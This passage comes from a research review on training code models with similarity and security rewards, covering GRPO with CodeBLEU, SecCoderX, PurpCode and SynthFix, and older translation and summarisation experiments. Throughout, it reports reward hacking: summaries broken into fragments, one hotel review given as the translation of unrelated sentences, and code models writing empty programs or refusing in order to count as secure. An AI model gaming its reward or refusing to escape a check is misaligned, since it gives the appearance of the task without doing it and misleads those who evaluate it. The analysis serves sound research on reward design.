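Training with GRPO on CodeBLEU did not increase the success rate. On FormAI, the rate was 1 point lower than the base model's, a difference of about two in 190 attempts that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). The results did vary less from run to run. Supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs gained 6 points over the base model (p = 0.049) and 7 over GRPO (p = 0.041), but neither gain would be statistically significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons that Lbath and colleagues made. GRPO training took 10 days, compared with 10 hours for supervised fine-tuning.

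The CodeBLEU reward rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off. The model's outputs came to look more like the reference code, but the verifier found the intended weakness no more often than before.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that this happened because such edits change only a few security-critical statements. Candidates that preserve most of the original function get similar CodeBLEU scores whether or not they contain the weakness. Farhad and Dass found an average overlap of 94% in syntax nodes within PrimeVul's pairs, which supports this explanation, because even the unchanged secure function would closely resemble the vulnerable reference.

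The training settings could also explain GRPO's result. It ran for one pass through the data with four candidates per function, compared with 16 in SWE-RL, and different settings might have worked better. Two other explanations are less likely. The components that review each edit could hide differences between the editing models by correcting their failures, but GRPO also failed to beat the base model in a shorter workflow without the review stage. Learning from real projects could also be hard to transfer to the synthetic test programs, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data did transfer.

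Both versions started from the base model, so the experiment does not show what a CodeBLEU reward would add after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues applied their reward at that stage in SeCuRepair. On SARD, the base model already succeeded so often that it had little room to improve.

Lbath and colleagues write that a reward for actually introducing the weakness could give a stronger signal. They did not use one because no automatic checker covers all 133 types of weakness that the workflow supports, and checking every output during training would take too much computation. Developers of repair models use similarity for the same reasons.

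### From passing tests to resisting attacks

SWE-RL and AVIATOR used similarity scores to judge different kinds of change, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. An ordinary bug fix often needs several connected changes, and a patch that shares more text with the human fix probably contains more of them. In AVIATOR, nearly all the text was already right, and success depended on a few statements. Vulnerability repair with whole-function scoring is closer to AVIATOR in this respect. Scoring only the patch, as SWE-RL does, makes it more like bug fixing, though a fix that adds a one-line check still leaves few tokens to compare.

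SWE-RL also used 273,000 bug fixes, about 45 times the 6,104 examples Yang and colleagues used for their supervised repair model. A noisy reward can still work if the errors average out over many problems, but there are far fewer vulnerabilities with known fixes than ordinary bugs.

Even a large gain on SWE-bench Verified would be weak evidence of better security, because its tests, like those of HumanEval, check ordinary behaviour. A repair can fix the reported bug and pass every test but leave out a bounds check or introduce a new flaw elsewhere. SWE-RL and Nemotron-Cascade counted the problems their models solved but did not check the patches for vulnerabilities.

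None of the three studies reports the secure rate of a model trained to repair vulnerabilities, meaning the share of its outputs that pass independent security checks and still do their job. AVIATOR comes closest, but its verifier confirmed that a weakness was present, which is easier than confirming that a repair has removed every way to exploit one. The verifier also did not establish that an attacker could reach the weakness in a real program.

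Rewarding a model for passing ordinary tests would not solve this problem, and in one respect it is worse than rewarding similarity. Tests that use only valid positions in the list would give all five versions of `set_price` the same reward, so the model would learn nothing about the bounds check. Similarity on the added lines at least separates the reference patch from the unchanged function, because the person who wrote the patch knew about the attack and included the check. The reference patch can therefore contain security information that is missing from the tests, even though the similarity score also rewards near misses.

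## What similarity rewards did to translation and summarisation models

Developers trained translation and summarisation models on similarity scores years before researchers did the same for vulnerability repair, and they often asked people to judge the output. Their experiments can therefore show whether the output improved along with the score. The results vary widely. Training on similarity made one model's summaries barely readable and led a translation model to translate hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same hotel review. In a more recent experiment, training on similarity worked about as well as training on a reward learned from human preferences.

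### Higher BLEU without better translations

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described a neural replacement for the phrase-based statistical methods that Google's translation service still used. They trained it by supervised learning until it stopped improving, then refined it with a mixture of supervised and reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a similar score, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference. It divides this count separately by the number of all such sequences in the output and the number in the reference, then takes the smaller result.

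Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score of a single English-to-French model from 38.95 to 39.92, but the English-to-German score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. Wu and colleagues then combined eight English-to-French models and asked bilingual raters to grade translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
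| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

The rating did not rise with BLEU. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU does not match what raters value. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural system, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. If roughly the same rate held, another 0.81 points of BLEU would add only about 0.14 to the rating, and a sample of 500 sentences might be too small to detect that. The result is therefore weak evidence that BLEU was a poor training reward, but Wu and colleagues had enough doubt to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

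### Summaries with high scores and poor readability

A year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found clear harm. They trained a neural network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary, and used ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling (yˢ) and another by always choosing the most probable next word (ŷ). With r as the ROUGE-L score, the loss was

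$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Minimising this loss makes the sampled summary more probable when it scores higher than the other one. Paulus and colleagues started from a supervised model and continued training it in two ways, with this loss alone and with a mixture that kept the supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{supervised}}$$

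They set γ to 0.9984, mainly to offset the different sizes of the two losses. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model wrote each one. In the table, ROUGE-1 is based on shared single words and ROUGE-2 on shared word pairs.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
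| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the lowest readability. Its summary of one motor-racing report broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, almost all the summaries ran to the maximum length, and many ended abruptly.

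The mixed objective produced a smaller ROUGE gain but the best human ratings. Its supervised part discourages improbable word sequences, including most sentence fragments, but does not guarantee accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the same report is easier to read, but it wrongly describes the driver Jenson Button as a team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". A similar mixture might make a repair model's code look more natural without making it more secure.

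*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why ROUGE is a poor reward. A reward has to score individual summaries, and ROUGE could hardly identify which of 2,500 human-rated summaries people liked, even though earlier work had found that it ranks whole systems much as people do. When Böhm and colleagues instead trained a model with a reward learned from those ratings, people rated its summaries significantly higher than those of the best earlier systems.

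*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that ROUGE's flaws probably grow when researchers use it as both the reward and the evaluation metric. SecureCode and SeCuRepair do much the same, using overlapping scores for both.

### ROUGE compared with a learned preference model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) tested how far a developer can optimise for ROUGE before summary quality falls, and compared ROUGE with reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. A supervised model wrote N summaries of each Reddit post, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. They increased N up to 2,048 and asked people to compare the selected summaries with human-written ones.

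Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models, and it appeared to fall faster after the peak. These results come from best-of-N, which selects outputs without training the model, so they do not directly test reinforcement learning on ROUGE. For the reward models, however, Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward.

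ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. ROUGE scores matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback.

The learned reward could also be over-optimised. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in PPO training, people at first preferred the new summaries, but then their preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's choices. Still, the reward learned from human judgement allowed more optimisation than ROUGE did before the summaries got worse.

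### Translations that score well for any source

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest case of metric gaming with a neural similarity score. BLEURT is a neural network trained to compare a translation with a reference and predict how people would rate it. It usually agrees with human ratings better than BLEU does. Yan and colleagues trained translation models against BLEURT and several other scores to see what behaviour each score encouraged.

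Each model first learned by supervised training. It then went through minimum risk training, which reduces

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{\hat{y}\in Y(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here x is the source sentence, y is the reference, and Y(x) is a set of candidate translations found by searching for the 12 most probable. The loss Δ is lower for higher-scoring candidates. As in GRPO, training moves probability toward the candidates that score best.

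#### How the researchers found them

Yan and colleagues tracked the other scores while optimising one. The table shows how four scores for English-to-German translation had changed when the optimised score peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.

| Optimised score | Its own change | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
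| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

Because the other scores had collapsed, the researchers read the BLEURT-trained model's translations. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model had produced the same garbled German hotel review, which praised the location and the staff. For another 386, it had produced a version that differed only in one capital letter. These two outputs made up 36% of its translations.

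The review scores well against almost any reference. BLEURT rated it 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations, and a model that produces one can score well regardless of the source sentence.

BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had a similar weakness. In German-to-English translation, the most common outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!" Using a recall-only version of BARTScore, Yan and colleagues found endings that a model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score. The syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU also ignore additions.

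Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data, which contains many similarly worded reviews, so the translation model had learned to produce such sentences easily. BLEURT's own training data came partly from translation corpora, and they suspect that this made it lenient toward the same sentences. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the resemblance between the texts. A stronger test would be to remove the reviews and retrain both models.

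#### What reduced them

One remedy was to keep some supervised training, as Paulus and colleagues had done:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{supervised}}$$

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the scores trained on human ratings rose. The supervised part of the loss penalises the model for producing a hotel review when the reference is about something else.

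Combining BLEURT with a second score also worked. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which is highest when every output is different. For 3,003 sentences, the maximum is log₂ 3003, or 11.55. The model trained on BLEURT alone reached 6.58, the same variety as about 96 equally common sentences. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to the reward restored the entropy to 11.55, so the model no longer repeated outputs. With COMET added, COMET scores and those from UniTE, another neural metric, rose by about 14.5%.

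Combining two scores works if an output that exploits one does badly on the other. It cannot remove a weakness that both share, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect one either. They judged the translations by automatic scores and by reading examples, but did not study human ratings. SecureCode's sum of CodeBLEU and BERTScore might prevent gibberish, but both scores can overlook a missing bounds check.

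Using BERTScore as a reward did not cause a collapse, which is mildly reassuring. But in English-to-German translation, BERTScore peaked after only 100 training steps, whereas BLEURT took 5,750. The model had changed little by step 100, so the experiment did not show what a longer or wider search for high BERTScores would find.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) obtained much better results from BLEU with modern language models. It first tested whether BLEU could predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. With reference answers from five strong language models, BLEU picked the preferred answer in 74.2% of pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters picked it in 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer did so in 65.1%.

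They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 instructions, most of them writing tasks, using BLEU as the reward. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the models' answers on four benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
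| Supervised, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models and gave Qwen2.5-7B most of the gain that the reward model did. Random rewards barely changed that model's score, so the improvement did not come from GRPO alone. In a smaller experiment, training with BERTScore and training with BLEU both gave a score of 44.2 when they used the same five references. An automatic fact-checker rated the BLEU-trained model above the one trained with the reward model on two of three sets of questions, and about level on the third.

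Supervised training for the same number of steps did slightly better than training with BLEU as the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, clearly better on Qwen2.5-3B, and about the same on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, the experiment is better evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model than that it improves on supervised training.

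Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of pairs. Both figures include ties, so they suggest the two models were about equally good but don't show that the BLEU-trained model was better.

Some older evidence also supports similarity rewards. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a model with a different score, GLEU, which also takes the uncorrected sentence into account. GLEU correlated highly with human evaluation of the competing systems. In both grammar correction and vulnerability repair, most of the input should stay the same, so including the input in the comparison may be useful for repair too. However, the agreement was between rankings of whole systems,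 so it is weaker evidence about individual corrections.

### Conditions that may explain the different results

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms for BLEU's success. They tested the effect of references directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest instructions with answers from different sources:

| Source of the reference answers | Average score |
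|---|---|
| The original dataset | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

With Gemini's references, the model in training barely improved on its starting score of 34.3. Gemini was a strong model, but its answers averaged 670 tokens, and the model in training could write at most 512. A useful reference therefore has to be a good answer that the model can come close to matching.

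A more basic problem was that some of the summaries Paulus and colleagues used as references were flawed. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article higher than its reference summary, at 6.23 to 5.54 on a 7-point scale. Length explained much of the gap, but a small difference remained after correcting for it. They examined 20 cases where people strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. A model that imitated the references perfectly would have reproduced these faults, just as a repair model can reproduce an incomplete security fix.

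The choice of training examples mattered as much as the references. Chang and colleagues ranked instructions by the BLEU score of the starting model's answers and compared training on 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. Training on the lowest-scoring instructions raised the average to 45.3, while training on the highest-scoring ones lowered it slightly, to 33.4. Vulnerability repair with whole-function scoring resembles training on the highest-scoring instructions, because an unchanged copy of the function already scores high. The comparison is only suggestive, since a high score usually means something different for a chatbot answer than for copied code.

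BLEU may also have done well because training was short. Chang and colleagues trained for one pass of 1,250 steps, or 40,000 sampled answers, and list training time among the factors they did not fully explore. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality rise before it fell, so a short run can look successful because it ends before the decline. The BLEUBERI results do not show whether quality would have fallen with longer training.

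The experiments also judged success differently. Paulus and colleagues asked people about readability separately, which revealed a fault that the ROUGE scores had not shown. Chang and colleagues relied mostly on a language model's overall judgements, with a small human check. Because this judge did not depend on BLEU, the gains it found are more convincing than a higher BLEU score would be. It could still overstate them if its preferences were similar to those of the models that wrote the references.

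### The cost of a single mistake

Even the favourable results may not carry over to security, because a small mistake can matter more in code than in a summary or translation. A summary usually loses a little quality for each poor word. On Wu and colleagues' scale, a translation with some grammar mistakes could still score 4 out of 6 if it kept most of the meaning. But in `set_price`, one wrong operator is enough to leave the function exploitable. A reward that brings outputs slightly closer to their references can therefore improve most summaries without making any function secure.

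Single words can matter in language too, for instance when a summary confuses who did what to whom. Stiennon and colleagues reversed people's roles in reference summaries, and their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. That model was trained on judgements from people who could notice such errors by reading. A wrong comparison operator is much harder to spot, and people comparing two pieces of code for general quality may not look for it.

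The most dramatic translation failures would be easier to catch in code. A compiler would reject a hotel review or a long string of "Mallorca!", and SeCuRepair gives no reward to a patch that does not parse. But neither safeguard stops a model from writing valid code that closely resembles the human fix and still contains the vulnerability.

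## Adding security checks to the reward: SecCoderX, PurpCode and SynthFix

Developers can add a security check to the reward so that vulnerable code doesn't score highly just because it resembles the reference. Attacking every output is too slow for most training runs, so they use a static analyser or a second model trained to detect vulnerabilities. These checks detect only flaws, so a program that does nothing would pass. The reward therefore needs another term to check that the code works, and some developers use similarity for that.

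### Empty code and refusals

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReaL, a system that trains models to write secure and maintainable code. In early experiments, the researchers rewarded only the absence of detected flaws, and the model learned to write empty programs or comments. Their final reward averages the detector's result with the share of unit tests that the code passes, and gives −1 to code that does not run. With equal weights, a file of comments could still earn 0.5 for having no detected flaws, as much as a working program with a vulnerability. Only a program that has no detected flaws and passes every test earns 1.

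Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report the same exploit in *PurpCode*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on examples that reason through security rules, then used GRPO on about 143,000 prompts, more than half of which were meant to elicit vulnerable code. They checked the outputs with CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser. Starting the analyser for each output was too slow, so they put many outputs in each request and could check thousands in under a minute.

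At first, a response earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model learned that writing no code always counts as secure, so Liu and colleagues changed the reward:

| Response to a secure-coding prompt | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes CodeGuru | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal without code | 1 | 0.8 |
| Code that CodeGuru flags | 0 | 0 |

They kept most of the credit for refusals because some prompts are malicious and because they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code. But 0.8 is a high reward for refusing. If the model's code for a prompt passes CodeGuru with probability p, writing code gets an average reward of p, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever p is below 0.8. If GRPO compares one secure program, two vulnerable ones and one refusal, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.8, and the refusal gets an advantage of +0.77. Training then makes refusals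 more likely on the prompts where the model still has the most to learn.

Other training data discourages refusal. About 46,000 prompts are coding problems with tests that a refusal would fail, and another 11,000 are security questions on which the model gets no credit if it refuses unnecessarily.

Evidence for the change itself is thin. Liu and colleagues report the exploit as an observation, without saying how often it occurred, and the main text does not compare models trained with the two versions of the reward. The finished model gives indirect evidence. The table shows their 14B version at each stage, next to the same base model trained with SafeCoder, an earlier fine-tuning method:

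| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning on rules | After reinforcement learning | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered (CyberSecEval) | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% | 26.3% |
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Secure and working code (CWEval, Python) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% |

The PurpCode model answered almost all harmless requests, so it did not simply learn to refuse. Its result on CodeLMSec, which uses a different analyser, CodeQL, shows that it also learned more than how to satisfy CodeGuru. Yet reinforcement learning did not improve the score on CWEval, the only one of these tests that requires the code to be both secure and correct. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so the test could easily miss a modest gain.

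SafeCoder's results show why a security score needs to be paired with a test of whether the code works. SafeCoder scores almost the same as PurpCode on CodeLMSec, but it produces code that is both secure and working less than half as often as the untrained model. Liu and colleagues attribute much of SafeCoder's apparent security to refusals.

### SecCoderX: similarity to the model's own earlier code

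Tests would rule out most empty programs, but someone has to write them for every prompt. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) considered that too much work for the 24,000 prompts they used in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. Their system, SecCoderX, instead compares each output with the code the same model wrote for the prompt before training. The assumption is that the earlier code mostly worked, so staying close to it should preserve function while a trained detector pushes the model towards security.

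The reward has four parts:

- The detector term, r_vul, is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise.
- The length term, r_len, is 1 if the output has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the earlier code. It is −0.5 for outputs 30–50% shorter, and −2 for anything shorter or longer than that.
- The similarity term, r_ast, is CodeBLEU's syntax match with the earlier code, from 0 to 1.
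- The format term, r_fmt, is 1 if the model puts its code in a marked block.

They combine as follows:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Similarity appears only in the last term, where the detector's verdict multiplies it. With a for the syntax match, a correctly formatted output earns:

| Detector's verdict | Length in the accepted range | 30–50% shorter | Any other length |
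|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 6 + 2a | 1.5 − a | −3 − 4a |
| Vulnerable | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

An output of acceptable length gets at least 6 if the detector passes it and exactly 2 if it doesn't, so similarity can't make up for a detected vulnerability. Wu and colleagues added the length condition because empty code would always count as "safe". An empty program has a syntax match of 0 and gets −3, compared with 2 for a vulnerable program of acceptable length. The accepted range lets code grow by more than it can shrink because most security fixes add code.

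Outside that range, the formula can score secure code below vulnerable code. If a six-line function needs four more lines of checks, the secure version is 67% longer and receives between −3 and −7, while a vulnerable output of the same length receives −1. Among secure outputs this long, those most similar to the earlier code score lowest, because the negative length term turns similarity into a penalty.

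#### When the earlier code was vulnerable

Wu and colleagues designed the prompts to induce vulnerabilities, so the earlier code will often contain one. The model gets no reward for similarity if the detector catches the vulnerability, but if the detector misses it, an unchanged copy gets the maximum reward of 8. A real fix with a syntax match of 0.7 gets 7.4. In a group with those two outputs and two others whose vulnerabilities are detected, the advantages are +1.10 for the copy and +0.89 for the fix, so training reinforces the vulnerable code slightly more than the repair.

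Similarity also determines the ranking when the detector passes every candidate of acceptable length. Their rewards then differ only in the 2a term, so the update favours the candidates that most resemble the old code.

How often this happens depends on the detector. It is an 8-billion-parameter model, and SecCoderX specifies which type of weakness it should look for. Across four benchmarks, the detector caught an average of 81% of vulnerable functions, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Its average F1 score, which combines these two measures, was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

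The detector did worse on PrimeVul, where it found 80.69% of the vulnerable functions with a precision of 50.29%. For a test set of 870 functions, half vulnerable and half patched, that means it flagged 351 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 347 of the 435 patched ones. It could barely tell a flaw from its fix, which is the distinction a reward for secure code most needs. The detector may do better on the code that models write during training, but Wu and colleagues did not measure that separately.

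The paper's example of good detection is a TensorFlow function with an out-of-bounds write. The detector's verdict is right, but its explanation is wrong. According to the explanation, the program checks the batch number only after writing, but in the printed code the check comes before the write. The code lacks a check for a negative batch number, which the explanation leaves out. Part of the detector's training rewarded only the final verdict, so that part did not penalize wrong explanations.

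#### Results

Even a noisy detector can be useful if its errors partly cancel out over many examples. Wu and colleagues evaluated SecCoderX with the checkers of two outside benchmarks, so the detector did not grade its own work. CWEval runs unit tests, while on CyberSecEval another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the code did what the prompt asked. The effective safety rate multiplies each output's function score by 1 if it is secure and 0 if it isn't, then averages the results. It is a version of the secure rate that gives partial credit for partly working code. The table averages the two benchmarks:

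| Model | Secure, before → after | Function score, before → after | Effective safety rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0 → 49.0 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 20.0 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6 → 55.4 | 52.4 → 51.0 | 28.4 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 → 54.0 | 57.3 → 56.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

SecCoderX raised the combined measure for all three models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered it for every model. Most of SecCoderX's gain for CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came from CyberSecEval. On CWEval, the effective safety rate rose by only 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama-7B. The CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 119 tasks, so each of these changes amounts to fewer than two tasks.

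On general programming problems, the chance that a single attempt passes rose for all three models on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 79.9% to 82.7% on HumanEval+. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes fell in three of the six comparisons, which suggests that the solutions became less varied.

Model size still mattered more than this training. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had an effective safety rate of 41.8 without the training, higher than the trained 7B model. Wu and colleagues also tested PurpCode-14B, which scored 32.0. On CyberSecEval, 76.5% of its outputs were secure, compared with 69.4% for the SecCoderX model, but its function score was lower, at 46.4 compared with 56.5. Refusals may explain part of both differences, since a refusal contains no vulnerability but does not complete the task.

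The clearest evidence on the similarity term comes from retraining Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one part of the reward removed:

| Reward | Secure | Function score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SecCoderX reward | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| Without the detector | 48.1 | 59.7 | 33.2 |
| Without the length term | 48.3 | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Without the similarity term | 56.0 | 50.8 | 36.4 |

Without the similarity reward, the model's code was secure more often but worked less often. Wu and colleagues conclude that similarity helps keep code working, and the function scores support this. But the effective safety rate was slightly higher without the similarity reward, so the reward did not, on balance, lead to more programs that were both working and secure.

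This is clearer on CWEval. The function score minus the effective safety rate gives the part of the function score that comes from vulnerable code, which was 21.8 points with the similarity term and 10.0 without it. Rewarding similarity to the earlier code thus seems to have preserved many programs that worked but were vulnerable. On CyberSecEval, however, the part from vulnerable code hardly changed, and the effective safety rate was 1.6 points higher with the similarity term. Wu and colleagues report one training run for each reward, so the effect needs to be replicated.

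Without the length term, the model did not collapse into writing empty code. Its function score rose slightly, while security fell by almost 6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length limit helps by keeping the model's search close to local fixes. Their reason for the term is sound, and the empty-code exploit did occur in both PurpCode and ReaL, but this experiment does not show that the length term prevents it. The similarity term stayed in place and may have discouraged empty code on its own.

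### SynthFix: a weighted sum of checks

SecCoderX and PurpCode train models to write new code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SYNTHFIX*, apply security checks to repair. For each batch of training examples, a small neural network called a router chooses between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \sum_{c} \lambda_c\, s_c(x, \hat{y})$$

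Here x is the faulty code, ŷ is the repair, and each score s_c lies between 0 and 1. The scores measure:

- whether the repair parses;
- how closely its control-flow and data-flow graphs match those of the reference patch;
- whether it passes a linter, a program that looks for common coding mistakes, or a compiler check;
- how many vulnerability patterns Semgrep, a static analyser, finds in it;
- what share of the public tests it passes, where tests exist;
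- whether the edit adds typical repair code, such as bounds checks or error handling.

Zhang and colleagues do not give the weights. They write that tests and repair-like edits carry the most weight where tests exist, and that on security data the reward relies on parsing, linting, structure, similarity and Semgrep. The check with the wrong operator in `set_price` would do as well on the graph scores as it did under SeCuRepair's reward, and would also earn credit for adding a bounds check. Only a Semgrep rule or a test that tries the position just past the end would lower its reward.

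They trained five models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The table averages the results. "Reward training" means reinforcement learning on every batch after the same supervised warm-up:

| Test set | Cases | Measure | Supervised | Reward training | SynthFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyrepair (Python bugs) | 115 | Passes hidden tests | 75.0% | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| CodeFlaws (C bugs) | 389 | Passes hidden tests | 14.8% | 13.7% | 20.3% |
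| SVEN (vulnerabilities) | 16 | Cleared by Semgrep | 91.3% | 87.5% | 97.5% |

SynthFix's large lead comes mainly from choosing among several repair attempts, not from the reward. The supervised and reward-trained models had one attempt at each repair, while SynthFix generated 16 and used the checks to pick one. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on CodeFlaws, the supervised model fixed 45 of 389 bugs and the reward-trained model fixed 41. SynthFix fixed 50 with a single attempt and 66 when choosing among 16. Selection therefore accounts for 16 of SynthFix's 21 extra repairs over the supervised model. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the supervised model would do with the same selection.

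The functional gains are still real for the whole system, because neither the reward nor the selector used the hidden tests. The security result is much weaker. It is based on 16 cases, most of them SQL injections, and five models, which gives 80 repairs for each method. Semgrep cleared 73 after supervised training, 70 after reward training and 78 with SynthFix.

Semgrep also contributes to the training reward, its score helps select the final repair, and its scan determines whether the vulnerability counts as fixed. Zhang and colleagues write that they reserve the security scan of the test cases for evaluation, but they also list the Semgrep score among the features used to rank each candidate. A repair chosen for its good Semgrep score will tend to pass the final Semgrep scan. The SVEN evaluation also includes no functional tests, so a repair that only deletes the flagged statement could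 count as a success.

Zhang and colleagues also report that CodeBLEU hardly distinguishes the three methods. SynthFix's score differs from the supervised model's by less than 1.4 points in 14 of 15 comparisons. They take this as evidence that CodeBLEU misses large differences in repair quality. However, they computed CodeBLEU on the single most probable output, while SynthFix's success rates come from repairs selected from 16 outputs. The models' single outputs may score similarly partly because they are similarly good.

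### Adding the check or making it a condition

SynthFix and ReaL add the security check to the other reward terms, whereas SecCoderX counts similarity only if the code passes the check. The four repair candidates from the earlier worked example (two unchanged copies, a near-copy and a secure rewrite) show the difference. Suppose one developer adds the two terms, giving similarity a weight of 0.8 and the security check, worth 1 or 0, a weight of 0.2, while another multiplies similarity by the check.

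| Candidate | Secure? | Similarity | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | No | 0.89 | 0.71 | +0.74 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Unchanged copy | No | 0.89 | 0.71 | +0.74 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Near-copy | No | 0.86 | 0.69 | +0.21 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 0.51 | 0.61 | −1.69 | 0.51 | +1.73 |

When the reward adds similarity and the security check, high similarity can make up for a failed check, and training still discourages the only secure repair. Multiplying the two reverses this. Giving the check more weight in the sum would also work in this case. Above a weight of about 0.27, the rewrite scores higher than the copies, and above 0.5, no difference in similarity can outweigh the check.

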